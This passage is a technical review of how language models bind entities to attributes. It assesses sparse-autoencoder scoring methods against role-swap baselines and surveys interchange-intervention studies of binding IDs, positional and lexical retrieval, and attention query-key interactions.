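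F1 is the easiest of these scores to misread, because a latent that is active on all four texts gets 0.67, which looks like partial success. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) labelled latents by F1 on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In one of their tests, a latent needed an F1 of at least 0.6 to count as interpretable. If Mary is the recipient as often as she is the giver, a latent for "Mary is mentioned" scores 0.67 as a detector of "Mary is the recipient" and would meet that threshold.

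Their method avoids this mistake by scoring several candidate labels for each latent and keeping the best. The candidates include a name in a given role, a role combined with the order of the names, groups of names, and role-blind labels for a name anywhere in the sentence. For a "Mary is mentioned" latent, the role-blind label has an F1 of 1, so it scores higher than the label with a role.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, compared roles more directly on the same kind of prompt. He trained an SAE on GPT-2's activations at the last token and averaged each latent's value separately over prompts where a name was the recipient and prompts where it was the giver. Each of the 16 names had at least one latent that averaged 30 to 52 for the recipient and 0 to 7 for the giver, so these latents aren't marginal. But they may not be binding latents either, because the giver's name occurs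 twice in the prompt and the recipient's once. Exchanging the roles therefore changes the word counts, which could change a plain sum. The model is also about to output the recipient's name at the last token, so a latent for "the next word is Mary" would have the same averages.

Munigety also tested ten of these latents as detectors, and all ten separated the two groups of prompts perfectly. But the negative prompts didn't contain the name at all, so a role-blind latent would have done equally well. None of the ten was the dominant latent for any name outside the training set. Three other latents dominated, one of which responded most strongly to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. So an SAE can have role-specific latents for the names it was trained on and much coarser ones for other names.

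### A transformer with a known address code

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (ICML workshop, 2026) uses a small transformer whose binding code is known, so its SAEs can be graded against that code. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by a member of the project, gives the details.

Each prompt lists five to eight facts, written as an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma. It ends with a query made of a relation, an entity and a question mark, and the model has to supply the second entity of the matching fact. The query reverses the order of entity and relation used in the facts, which makes it harder for the model to answer by continuing a repeated sequence. The model has two attention layers with two heads each and no MLPs. After training on 16 million examples, it answered every test prompt correctly.

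Linear probes found the parts of each fact at its comma. One first-layer head holds the address, and probes on its output identified the entity, the relation and their combination with 100% accuracy. The other first-layer head holds the payload, meaning the answer, which probes also identified with 100% accuracy. Before the first layer, a probe for the answer at the comma was 1.13% accurate, about chance for 100 entities.

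To get the 99.8% figure for the additive address, the project averaged the address vector for each of 1,000 entity-relation pairs and compared each average with the sum of an overall mean, an entity vector and a relation vector. The cosine similarity between the averages and the sums is 0.9996 on average and never below 0.9921. The second layer matches the query against these addresses. In every test prompt, both of its heads gave the right comma the highest score, by an average margin of more than 100 over the highest-scoring wrong one.

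To confirm that the model uses the addresses, the project gave the comma of another fact an address matching the query. With two matching addresses, the model became uncertain between the two answers. When the project also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the other fact's answer. Together, the two changes moved the logit difference, measured as the other answer minus the correct one, from −24.46 to +24.49.

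The project trained two SAEs with 1,024 latents each and about eight active per token. One used the output of the address head, and the other used the residual stream after the first layer, which contains both address and payload. They explained about 99.9% and 99.7% of the variance, but single latents matched the known parts unevenly:

| Site | Part of the fact | Mean best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Address head output | Entity | 0.585 |
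| Address head output | Relation | 0.778 |
| Residual stream | Payload | 0.958 |
| Residual stream | Entity and relation together | 0.195 |

The 0.195 needs a baseline. The write-up gives 100 classes for the payload and 1,000 entity-relation pairs. If the first entity comes from the same 100, there are ten relations. A latent that detects one entity perfectly and ignores the relation then has a recall of 1 on each of that entity's addresses and a precision of 1/10, assuming that the relations are equally common. Its F1 is

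$$\frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 0.18$$

An SAE with 100 such latents and no conjunctive latents would score 0.18 on the joint address, so 0.195 is barely above the score expected with no conjunctive recovery. Perfect latents for 16 of the 1,000 addresses would be enough to raise the score from 0.18 to 0.195. The SAE probably doesn't have perfect entity latents, so some of its latents may be partly conjunctive, but the score is too low to show it.

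One latent per address was unrealistic in the residual stream because it would take 1,000 latents for the addresses and 100 for the payloads, and only 1,024 were available. An additive address needs only 100 entity latents and ten relation latents.

The entity and relation scores are therefore better evidence about what the SAE missed. The entity score of 0.585 is far above the 0.18 that latents for single addresses would get as entity detectors, so this SAE doesn't simply list pairings, but its entity latents aren't clean either. A latent would score 0.585 if it were active on only 41% of an entity's facts and nowhere else, or if it were active on all of them but with only 41% precision. Reporting precision and recall separately would show whether the SAE split entities into several latents or merged them.

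The workshop paper reports that the model kept its full accuracy when it ran on the SAE's reconstructions, so the latents together preserve the address. But few individual latents correspond to one part of the address. *Investigating Relational Composition* calls this a small example of the "dark matter" that Wattenberg and Viégas warned about, and "not a full dark-matter result", which seems right. Comparing the F1 scores with the 100% probe accuracy exaggerates the gap, since a probe can combine every dimension of the activation while best F1 uses only one latent. Training the same linear probe on all the latents would be a fairer comparison.

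None of these scores comes from swapped inputs. In a role-swap test of this model, a researcher would swap the answers of two facts. At each comma, the entity and relation latents should keep their values and the payload latent should change. The payload score of 0.958 suggests that the payload latent would change correctly. It is less clear that the entity and relation latents would keep their values, because their scores were measured only at the address head's output, and the write-up describes the address as harder to recover from the residual stream.

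#### Why an SAE may learn the wrong parts

Makelov and colleagues found that an SAE may miss information the model uses when stronger information is present at the same site, which they call feature occlusion. In GPT-2, one attention head that helps produce the recipient's name receives information about both the recipient and the giver, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Their SAEs found clear latents for many individual recipients but for few givers. The recipient vectors were slightly longer than the giver vectors, and as the researchers shortened them, the number of giver latents rose steadily. Role information is particularly likely to be missed because it is often weaker than content at the same site.

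The SAE can also make the opposite error and learn a single latent for a pair that the network represents as two separate parts. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* examines the argument that the sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose an entity and a relation have perpendicular unit directions and are both present with strength 1. Two separate latents add $1 + 1 = 2$ to the penalty, while a single latent pointing halfway between the directions reconstructs the same vector and adds only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If the two occur together often enough, the SAE can lower its loss by giving the combination its own latent.

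A conjunctive latent may therefore reflect the SAE's training rather than how the network encodes information. In the small transformer, the joint address is almost exactly additive, so a high score on it would have reflected the SAE's training. Conjunctive latents are stronger evidence about the network if the activation itself has an interaction term.

### Order carried by a latent's value

Best F1 and flip share both treat a latent as either on or off, so they fail when the network encodes order by magnitude. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, also from a 2026 ICML workshop, studied a model that copies an ordered pair of inputs and marks their order by magnitude, like the model in *Order by Scale*.

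The paper trained SAEs on this model and looked for latents whose values follow the order. In one SAE, a single latent tracked how much more the model attends to the first input than to the second, with a correlation of 0.807, or about 65% of the variance in the attention difference. The absolute correlation was below 0.004 for 98% of the latents, so the order information is concentrated in very few of them.

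A correlation doesn't show that the latent affects the output, so the researchers scaled the latent. The model then swapped its two outputs in 49.8% of all cases, and in 77.8% of the cases where the latent was active. Scaling can't change a latent whose value is zero, so the two figures imply that the latent is active in about 64% of cases ($0.498/0.778$). In the other 36%, something else must represent the order. The latent is part of the model's code for order, but anyone claiming that it represents order in this model would need to say how often it does so.

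At a threshold of 0, a latent that is active for both orders gets the same F1 as one that ignores order. Trying several thresholds can help, as in the last row of the table of latents, but only if one threshold separates the two orders across all inputs. If the values also depend on which items are in the pair, the researcher has to compare each input with its own swap, as the value change does.

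The small models in these two workshop papers each had a known code to check an SAE against. Large language models have no known code, and a score for them depends much more on the choice of comparison.

### Trained SAEs on subject-verb-object sentences

Zhang and McCoy treat pairings such as "actor as subject" as the ground truth for their simple sentences. They trained two kinds of SAE on three embedding models and three language models. The top-k SAEs were trained without labels. The supervised SAEs had one latent for each of the 159 pairings and an additional loss that trained each latent to be high when its pairing was present. Every SAE's reconstruction explained at least 96% of the variance.

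Zhang and McCoy's quality score for a latent is the probability that the latent has a higher value on a random sentence with its assigned pairing than on a random sentence without it, counting ties as half. Top-k latents have no assigned pairings, so Zhang and McCoy assigned each one the pairing it scored best on in the training set and then scored it on test sentences. The SAE's score is the average over its latents.

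| Model | Type | Top-k SAE quality | Supervised SAE quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 72.52% | 99.99% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 92.63% | 97.26% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 80.84% | 99.40% |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 94.11% | 99.78% |
| OLMo2-13B | Language | 93.97% | 99.85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 97.94% | 99.45% |

The top-k scores are higher for the language models than for the embedding models, but the two groups are not directly comparable because Zhang and McCoy selected the SAEs differently. They chose the language models' SAEs for their quality on validation data and the embedding models' SAEs for the best balance of sparsity and reconstruction.

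High values in this table look like evidence that the latents distinguish "actor as subject" from "actor as object". The score barely tests this. The full set has $77 \times 77 \times 5 = 29{,}645$ sentences, one for every combination of subject, object and verb. Take a latent that is active whenever "actor" is in the sentence, whatever its role, and score it on "actor as subject":

- The actor is the subject in $77 \times 5 = 385$ sentences, and the latent is active on all of them.
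- The actor is not the subject in $76 \times 77 \times 5 = 29{,}260$ sentences. In $76 \times 5 = 380$ of these the actor is the object, so the latent is active there too and the comparison is a tie. It is inactive on the rest.

The share of ties is $380/29{,}260 = 1/77$, and each costs half a point:

$$1 - \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{77} \approx 0.9935$$

A latent that does not distinguish roles scores about 99.35%. The verbs have only one role in these sentences, so their latents can score 100%. A dictionary of 159 role-blind latents would average 99.37%.

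Every top-k score in the table is below that figure, including GPT-OSS's 97.94%, so none of them is evidence that the latents encode roles. ModernBERT's supervised score of 99.99% is high enough that its latents must distinguish roles, but the supervised scores for Qwen3-Embedding and GPT-OSS are less than a tenth of a point above the role-blind average. The supervised latents probably encode roles in these models too, since their training penalised a latent for being high when its word had the other role. The quality score is a poor way to show this because a perfect dictionary scores only about 0.6 points higher than a role-blind one.

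Comparing each sentence only with its swap fixes this. The set contains every combination, so it already includes $2{,}926 \times 5 = 14{,}630$ swap pairs, such as "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". A role-blind "actor" latent has the same value on both sentences in a pair, so every comparison is a tie and its score falls from 99.35% to 50%. A latent for "actor as subject" still scores 100%. Existing SAEs could be rescored this way without retraining.

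Averaging over latents can also hide missing pairings. An SAE with 1,024 latents could have several good ones for "actor as subject" and none for "chef as object", and the average wouldn't reflect the gap. It would be better to take the best latent for each of the 154 noun pairings, score it on swaps, and average over pairings. The scores would also show how many pairings the dictionary covers.

A low score on this test would suggest a problem with the SAE rather than the activations, at least in ModernBERT, because linear probes on the same activations identified the subject in 99.26% of test sentences and the object in 96.49%. A high score would not show whether the latents represent "actor as subject" or "actor comes first", because the set has no passive sentences.

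## Exchanging candidate binding components between inputs

A latent can change exactly as a role swap requires and still have no effect on the model's answers. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change it while holding the rest of the activation fixed. An interchange intervention does this by replacing the candidate component with its value from a run on another input.

### How the exchange works

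The procedure needs two texts. The target is the text the model answers a question about, and the source supplies the replacement value.

1. Run the model on the source and save the activation $h_s$ at the chosen layer and token.
2. Run the model on the target as far as the same site, where its activation is $h$.
3. Replace the candidate component of $h$ by its value in $h_s$ and let the model finish.
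4. Compare the answer with the one the model gives without the replacement.

If the candidate is a set of directions, and $P$ is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along them, step 3 is

$$h \leftarrow h + P(h_s - h)$$

If the candidate is a set $S$ of SAE latents, where latent $i$ has value $f_i$ and dictionary direction $d_i$, it is

$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_{i \in S}\big(f_i(h_s) - f_i(h)\big)\,d_i$$

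Both formulas leave the rest of $h$ alone, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

A binding component records which items belong together but not what the items are. Exchanging it should therefore re-pair the answers without changing the set of possible answers. For example, in "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand.", giving each country the other's binding component should make the model place Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. Even if the replacement values come from a text about Japan, the model should not answer "Japan", since that would mean the component carries content.

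This check works only if the source contains something the target lacks. If the source is the target's own role swap, "Thailand" is both the re-paired answer and the source's answer, so a component that merely carries the word "Thailand" would pass. The researcher should also ask about both people. If the exchange makes the model answer "Thailand" for both, it has created a preference for Thailand without re-pairing anything.

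An exchange that changes nothing is harder to interpret. The model may not use the component, the edit may be too small, or the same information may also be present at a neighbouring token that the edit didn't cover. To deal with weak edits, Dawlah and colleagues require each intervention to have a minimum effect on behaviour, and they treat a "no binding" result below that minimum as uninterpretable. They also check their editing method by replacing one identity with another, such as "doctor" with "nurse". This isn't a role swap, but it shows whether such edits can change the model's behaviour at all.

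### Exchanging binding IDs

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* proposed matching tags called binding IDs, and most later work on binding in language models builds on the experiments that support them. Feng and Steinhardt mainly used LLaMA-30B and texts about two people and two countries. They replaced a token's activations at every layer at once and froze the activations at later names and countries, so that the change could reach the answer only through the replaced token.

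Their first experiment tested what they call factorizability, meaning that the activations at each token contain all the information the model needs about that token's item. Suppose the original input says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the source input says that Carol lives in the capital of Japan. If the researcher replaces the activations at "France" with those at "Japan", the model gives Tokyo a high probability when asked about Alice and still gives Bangkok the highest probability when asked about Bob. If the researcher also replaces the activations at "Alice" with those at "Carol", the model answers Tokyo for Carol, and for Alice it spreads its probability about evenly over the candidates.

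In the source, Japan belonged to Carol, but after the replacement it belongs to Alice. The activations at a country therefore hold the country and its tag, but not the person's name in any form that the model uses for this task. So "Alice's country" would be the wrong label for a latent at "France", even if the latent is active in all the texts the label predicts, because the model would assign the country to whichever person has the matching tag.

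The next experiment tested whether the model retrieves a country by its position in the text. LLaMA models apply position information inside each attention step and don't add it to the residual stream, so a researcher can change a token's apparent position without changing its activation. Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other one step at a time, then did the same with the countries. When the names had fully changed places, the answers hardly differed. Moving the countries had a small effect, which fits the model's general bias toward later attributes. The model therefore doesn't retrieve countries by their apparent position. The tags could still encode order, because the model computed them from the text in its original order.

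The third experiment exchanged the tags directly. Feng and Steinhardt averaged over 500 samples to estimate the difference between the tags of the first and second countries, then added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. They treated the names in the same way. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that fits the original text:

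| Tags exchanged | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person | Same edit with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 and 1.00 |

Exchanging one side reverses the answers, and exchanging both restores them. A component that only disrupted the model could not restore the answers. The random vectors had the same length as the real ones, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit, not only its size.

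These figures don't quite establish that the set of possible answers stays the same, because calibrated accuracy compares only the attributes in the text and can't detect an answer from outside it. A harder task gives better evidence. The question adds facts such as "The person living in Edinburgh likes rust" and asks for a person's favourite colour, so the model has to combine the pairing with these new facts. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, accuracy fell from 0.73 and 0.79 to between 0.24 and 0.28 when the tags on one side were swapped, and returned to 0.71 and 0.77 when the tags on both sides were swapped. The later steps of the model's reasoning therefore follow the exchanged pairing.

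The tags also work outside the texts they come from. With three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt first removed the tag differences, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33). They then added tag differences that they had estimated on another task:

| Where the tags came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| Texts that list all the names before the countries | 0.87 |
| Texts about favourite foods | 0.80 |
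| Texts about coloured shapes | 0.71 |
| Texts with a one-sentence biography per person | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

A model can use tags from a text about coloured shapes to match people with countries, so the tags can't depend much on content. A latent proposed as such a tag should also work across topics. If exchanging it re-pairs people and countries but not colours and shapes, it is probably specific to the topic.

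But a decomposition doesn't need a separate latent for each tag. Feng and Steinhardt built new tags by adding and subtracting multiples of the estimated ones. These also worked when the two tags in a text were far enough apart, but accuracy was near 50% when they were close together. The tags seem to occupy a continuous space, which a few graded latents could describe.

Feng and Steinhardt also found that the model does not use tags in the multiple-choice task, where replacing the activations at the ends of the option words reversed its choice of label. If the model used tags, this replacement should have had no effect, because each option word has the same place in the list in both texts. The option's own tokens must therefore hold the label, a form of co-location that Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. So a decomposition that treats tags as the binding component can be right about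 one task and wrong about another.

### A direction for order

In the texts about people and countries, a pair's tag always matches its place in the list. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked whether the model's binding depends on order. Their texts describe the contents of seven boxes, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and end with "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's letter in this last phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the boxes lined up along the main direction in the order the text introduced them.

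They then added fixed steps along this direction to the activation for the first box. In one text, the boxes held coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and the model normally answered "coffee". With one to six steps added, it answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". Five of the six answers match the number of steps, and the third repeats "map" instead of giving "coat". In two other examples, five of six answers also matched. All the answers came from the text, as expected if the component only selects among the text's contents. Dai and colleagues explain the misses by saying that each place in the order occupies a range of values, so a fixed step sometimes stays within a range or jumps over one.

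They also checked that the direction doesn't simply encode a token's absolute position in the text. Putting filler words before the list shifts every token in it without changing their order. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and almost not at all with filler length.

The most important control for a role-swap test used texts that mention objects and boxes near each other without pairing them, as in "the bell and Box F are scattered around". If the direction encoded binding, the values for objects and boxes should no longer match in these texts, but they still correlated strongly, only slightly less than in the original texts. Dai and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly encodes order, which the model then uses to find the right object.

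Passing an interchange test is not enough to show that a latent represents binding. Exchanging a latent for "second in the list" between inputs would also re-pair the answers, but that latent would be active even in a list that pairs nothing. A decomposition with such a latent may still describe the model correctly if the latent is labeled as representing order. Including unpaired lists among the test inputs can help researchers choose between the two labels.

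### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

With more than a few pairs, order turns out to be only part of the explanation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could find the answer to "What does Tim love?":

- Positional retrieval works out which group the question is about, such as the fourth, and takes the item from that group.
- Lexical retrieval uses the name in the question and takes the item that belongs with "Tim".
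- Reflexive retrieval uses a pointer to the answer's own token, which an earlier step has already found.

The reflexive mechanism sounds odd, but a model that can't copy "tea" back to "Tim" needs something like it to answer "Who loves tea?"

To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts in which each mechanism leads to a different answer. In the target, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Ann is in the source's second group, and the answer is pie. They replace the activation at the target's last token with the one from the source, just before the model retrieves its answer.

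| What the model uses from the replaced activation | Its value in the source | Answer in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Tea |
| The group's place in the list | Second | Jam, from the second group |
| The name in the question | Ann | Ale, which Ann loves in the target |
| The pointer to the answer | Pie | Pie, which the target also mentions |

Because "pie" is also the source's own answer, this design can't distinguish a pointer from the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source so that Ann loves cod, which the target never mentions. A copied answer would make the model output "cod", while a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to refer to in the target. The model didn't output "cod" when the swap was made at the layer used in the main experiments, but it did when the swap was made one layer later. So the activation holds a pointer at the earlier layer, and the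 model converts it into an answer in the next layer.

#### The same test with four texts

The four texts about Alice and Bob allow a smaller version of this design. Let the target be "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." with a question about Alice, so that the normal answer is France. The table gives the answer that each mechanism predicts after the exchange at the last token:

| Source | Source's question | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive |
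|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob lives in France. Alice lives in Thailand. | Bob | France | Thailand | France |
| Alice lives in Thailand. Bob lives in France. | Alice | France | France | Thailand |
| Bob lives in Thailand. Alice lives in France. | Alice | Thailand | France | France |

Each source changes the answer under only one mechanism. The middle row is the plain role swap, in which the countries change places and the question stays the same. A researcher would probably try this exchange first, but it has no effect on a model that retrieves by position or by name, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the last token has nothing to do with binding. If the answer does change, the cause may be a pointer or the word "Thailand" itself, so this row also needs a version with a country that the target doesn't mention.

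#### Results on longer lists

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks. They ran two of these models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on all ten tasks. Positional retrieval consistently dominated at both ends of a list of 20 groups and was weak in the middle. Many of the middle answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted came from groups near the one that position would have selected, so the positional signal there is imprecise but not absent.

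The other two mechanisms make up for this imprecision. In groups of three items, the models mainly used reflexive retrieval when the question asked for the first item and lexical retrieval when it asked for the last. They used both for the middle item.

To test whether the three mechanisms together explain the model's answers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the score of the answer from group $i$:

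$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval select. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and its width depends on where $i_P$ is in the list. The other terms each add a fixed amount to one group. The researchers ran 150 interchange interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, fitted the weights on 70% of the combinations, and kept the rest for validation and testing.

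They compared the formula's predictions with the probabilities that the model itself gave after each exchange. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon similarity, is 1 for identical probability distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. The results are for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters on one task:

| Version of the formula | Question asks for first item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
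| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Position only, without blur | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's headline figure of 95% agreement is this similarity averaged over the three columns, not the share of answers the formula predicts correctly. Treating all groups alike already scores about 0.5, but the improvement over that baseline is large, and a formula with exact positions alone scores below it. The formula fits well even though it simply adds the terms, while the paper found that the mechanisms strengthen or suppress one another when they select nearby groups.

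These results make it doubtful that a decomposition can identify a single binding component in a language model. Exchanging a set of order latents may completely re-pair the answers in a text with two pairs but do little in the middle of a list of 20. The decomposition would then be incomplete, even though it passed the short test. The table also suggests that latents covering position and the name in the question, but not the pointer, should explain questions about the last item in a group well and questions about the first item poorly.

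### How training changes the mechanism

Which mechanism a model uses also depends on its training data. *Seeing to Generalize* applied the same intervention to related models on text inputs with up to eight objects. Models trained only on text relied on position, while models also trained on images mainly matched the content of the query. Adding noise to the text-only training made the model match content somewhat more often, but it still relied mainly on position. A binding component found in one model therefore may not be used by a model with the same architecture but different training.

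*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* studied this dependence in networks trained from scratch. Each input lists an entity, its attribute, a second entity and its attribute, then repeats one of the entities as the question. Two exchanges on the transformer replaced the output of individual attention heads at the question with their output from a second input. In the first exchange, the two inputs list the same pairs in opposite orders, so the correct answer stays the same and only the pair's position differs. Two heads in the first layer carried this position. In the second exchange, the two attributes are swapped between inputs, so the correct answer differs. The heads that carried the attribute were spread over several later layers, so this network finds the pair and fetches its attribute in separate steps.

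The paper then exchanged average tag vectors at the question and counted how often the model gave the other entity's attribute. These flips depended on how varied the training data was:

- With a large vocabulary in which any token could be an entity or an attribute, the flip rate was 100%.
- When every token always had the same role during training, it fell to 44%.
- With a vocabulary of only five tokens, it was 23%.

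The fall to 44% may overstate how much of the mechanism is missing. The paper measures flips in such conditions on inputs that reverse the tokens' usual roles. A flip counts only if the model gives exactly the other entity's attribute, so the score would also be low if the model failed on these unfamiliar inputs.

A multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and receives all five tokens as one long vector, also reached a flip rate of 100%. A complete reversal therefore shows that a network uses the difference between a question about the first pair and one about the second, and that this difference has a consistent direction, but it doesn't show that the network matches tags through attention. A decomposition that passes the flip test has found that direction, but not necessarily the algorithm that uses it.

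### Entities with several relations

In the texts so far, each entity has one attribute, so the model only has to keep the pairs apart. Ordinary texts give several attributes for each person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used passages in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. They gave each attribute an entity index and a relation index, numbered in order of introduction. Berlin has entity index 2 and relation index 2 because Jose is the second person and living somewhere is the second relation.

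Dai and colleagues collected activations at the attributes in layer 15 of Llama 3 8B and fitted a regression to predict both indices. Two to five directions were enough to do this almost perfectly. Plotted along the two main directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. Qwen 3 8B showed similar structure. They call each place in the grid a cell.

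To test whether the models use the grid, researchers moved an attribute's activation towards about 10,000 points on the plane and recorded how strongly the model still favoured that attribute as the answer. This preference was strongest in the attribute's own cell and fell smoothly outside it. Stronger pushes along the grid's directions sharply lowered accuracy, while pushes along random directions had little or no effect.

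Shifting one index at a time provides evidence that these directions select among attributes, whereas lower accuracy alone would only show that the model needs them. The question had the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where "Perm" indicates the relation without naming it. Shifting the relation index by one at the example's attribute, "Perm", lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the attribute with the next relation. Shifting the entity index at the name, or either index at the last token, changed the scores correspondingly.

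The grid reflects more than order. When the researchers wrote passages in which some relations had similar meanings, such as working as a coach and serving as an editor, attributes of similar relations lay closer together along the grid's directions. The grid's location also varies by topic. Directions fitted on one topic predicted the indices in another with uneven accuracy, and adding a fixed offset for each pair of topics and each cell improved the predictions.

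An exchange in a role-swap test has to specify which index it changes, entity or relation. If a decomposition's only binding latents mark the first, second and third person, exchanging them could move all of Jose's attributes to Sean, but it could not exchange Jose's birthplace with the place where he lives. Passages with one attribute per person would never reveal this limitation. An SAE doesn't need a latent for every entity-relation pair, since entity latents and relation latents that are active together identify the pair. The researcher should check that exchanging the relation latents leaves the entity unchanged, and that exchanging the entity latents leaves the relation unchanged.

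The indices can also reveal a binding that contradicts a stereotype. In one text, the nurse lives in Singapore, the CEO lives in Canada, the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. Dai and colleagues predicted from the activation at "female" which person the word described. They were right in 95% of texts that fit the stereotype and 94% of those that contradict it, so the method doesn't seem to rely on which pairing is more common.

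### Binding in attention queries and keys

The experiments so far exchange parts of the residual stream, but the matching itself happens in attention. Each attention head computes a query vector $q$ at the token that is collecting information and a key vector $k$ at every earlier token. The larger the dot product of $q$ and $k$, the more the head draws from that token. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for the parts of these vectors that produce a match. They average the table of products $qk^\top$ over cases where the query and key agree on some feature, and subtract the average over cases where they disagree:

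$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{mismatch}]$$

If the two sets of cases are otherwise equal, the difference contains only the interaction due to that feature. A standard matrix decomposition then gives the directions in query space and key space that carry that interaction.

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on small attention heads they trained on two known features. It recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had room for both features. When they exchanged both features between the keys of two tokens, all the attention moved from one token to the other.

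They then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, using texts with nine objects in nine boxes and a question such as "Which box is the jam in?" Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. $\Delta C$ usually had two or three dimensions for order, and it had nine or ten for the identity of the object in the question, which corresponds to lexical retrieval. Exchanging either part between the keys of the correct box and another box moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging random parts of the same size did almost nothing.

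Exchanging everything relevant in the small heads moved all of the attention. In Llama, some attention did not move, so the heads there probably respond to something besides order and identity. Splitting a head's attention scores leads to the same conclusion. The dot product is linear in the query, so each score is exactly the sum of an order part, an identity part and a remainder, and the remainder was visible in the example that Lee and colleagues show. Reporting how much of the score a decomposition's latents account for can therefore serve as a check on its completeness.

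If order takes two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten, no single latent can fully represent either. Exchanging only the best latent could therefore move little attention even if the dictionary as a whole represents binding well, so the researcher should exchange groups of latents. These experiments measure where the heads attend, not what the model answers, so on their own they don't show that the model's answers follow the exchanged bindings.

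### When the text itself describes a swap

A text can also state a pairing and then change it. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses texts in which Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy. Each text then gives the instruction "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" and asks about Box R. The model could update its representation of all the boxes as soon as it reads the instruction, or it could keep the original pairing and apply the swap only when it answers.

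Their interchange interventions favour the second account. Information about the sock went straight from its original mention to the answer, while information about the boxes passed through the instruction and the question. Replacing the activation at the full stop after the instruction mainly affected the box named in the question. Replacing the activation at the final colon had a stronger and more consistent effect for all three boxes. If the model had already built the new arrangement by the full stop, the activation there should have contained all of it.

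Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads responsible by replacing only the signal that one head sends to another. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly. The full model answered 100% correctly, and randomly chosen sets of heads answered 34%, about the one in three expected by chance.

One group of these heads selects where to read. In one test, the source text listed the boxes in a different order, which moved the correct answer. Copying the group's attention weights from the source raised the score of the object at that new place in the target text by 6.79. When the source had the same arrangement but different objects, such as an egg, the egg's score rose by only 0.26. The group therefore passes on a location and hardly any content, as expected of a binding component.

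The researchers also tested whether these heads work by matching tags. They estimated the difference between two tags in the heads' queries and keys and used it to shift one or both. Attention shift in the table is the change in the log of the ratio between attention to the new tag's tokens and attention to the original tag's tokens. A value of 2.66 means the ratio grew about 14-fold.

| Shifted in Gemma 2 (9 billion) | Attention shift | Change in logit difference | Cases where the most attended tag changed |
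|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 | 6% |
| Query | 2.66 | 4.25 | 47% |
| Keys of boxes | 1.92 | 0.04 | 42% |
| Keys of objects | 2.25 | 4.35 | 35% |
| Keys of boxes and objects | 2.08 | 3.51 | 31% |
| Query and all keys | −0.12 | 1.57 | 12% |

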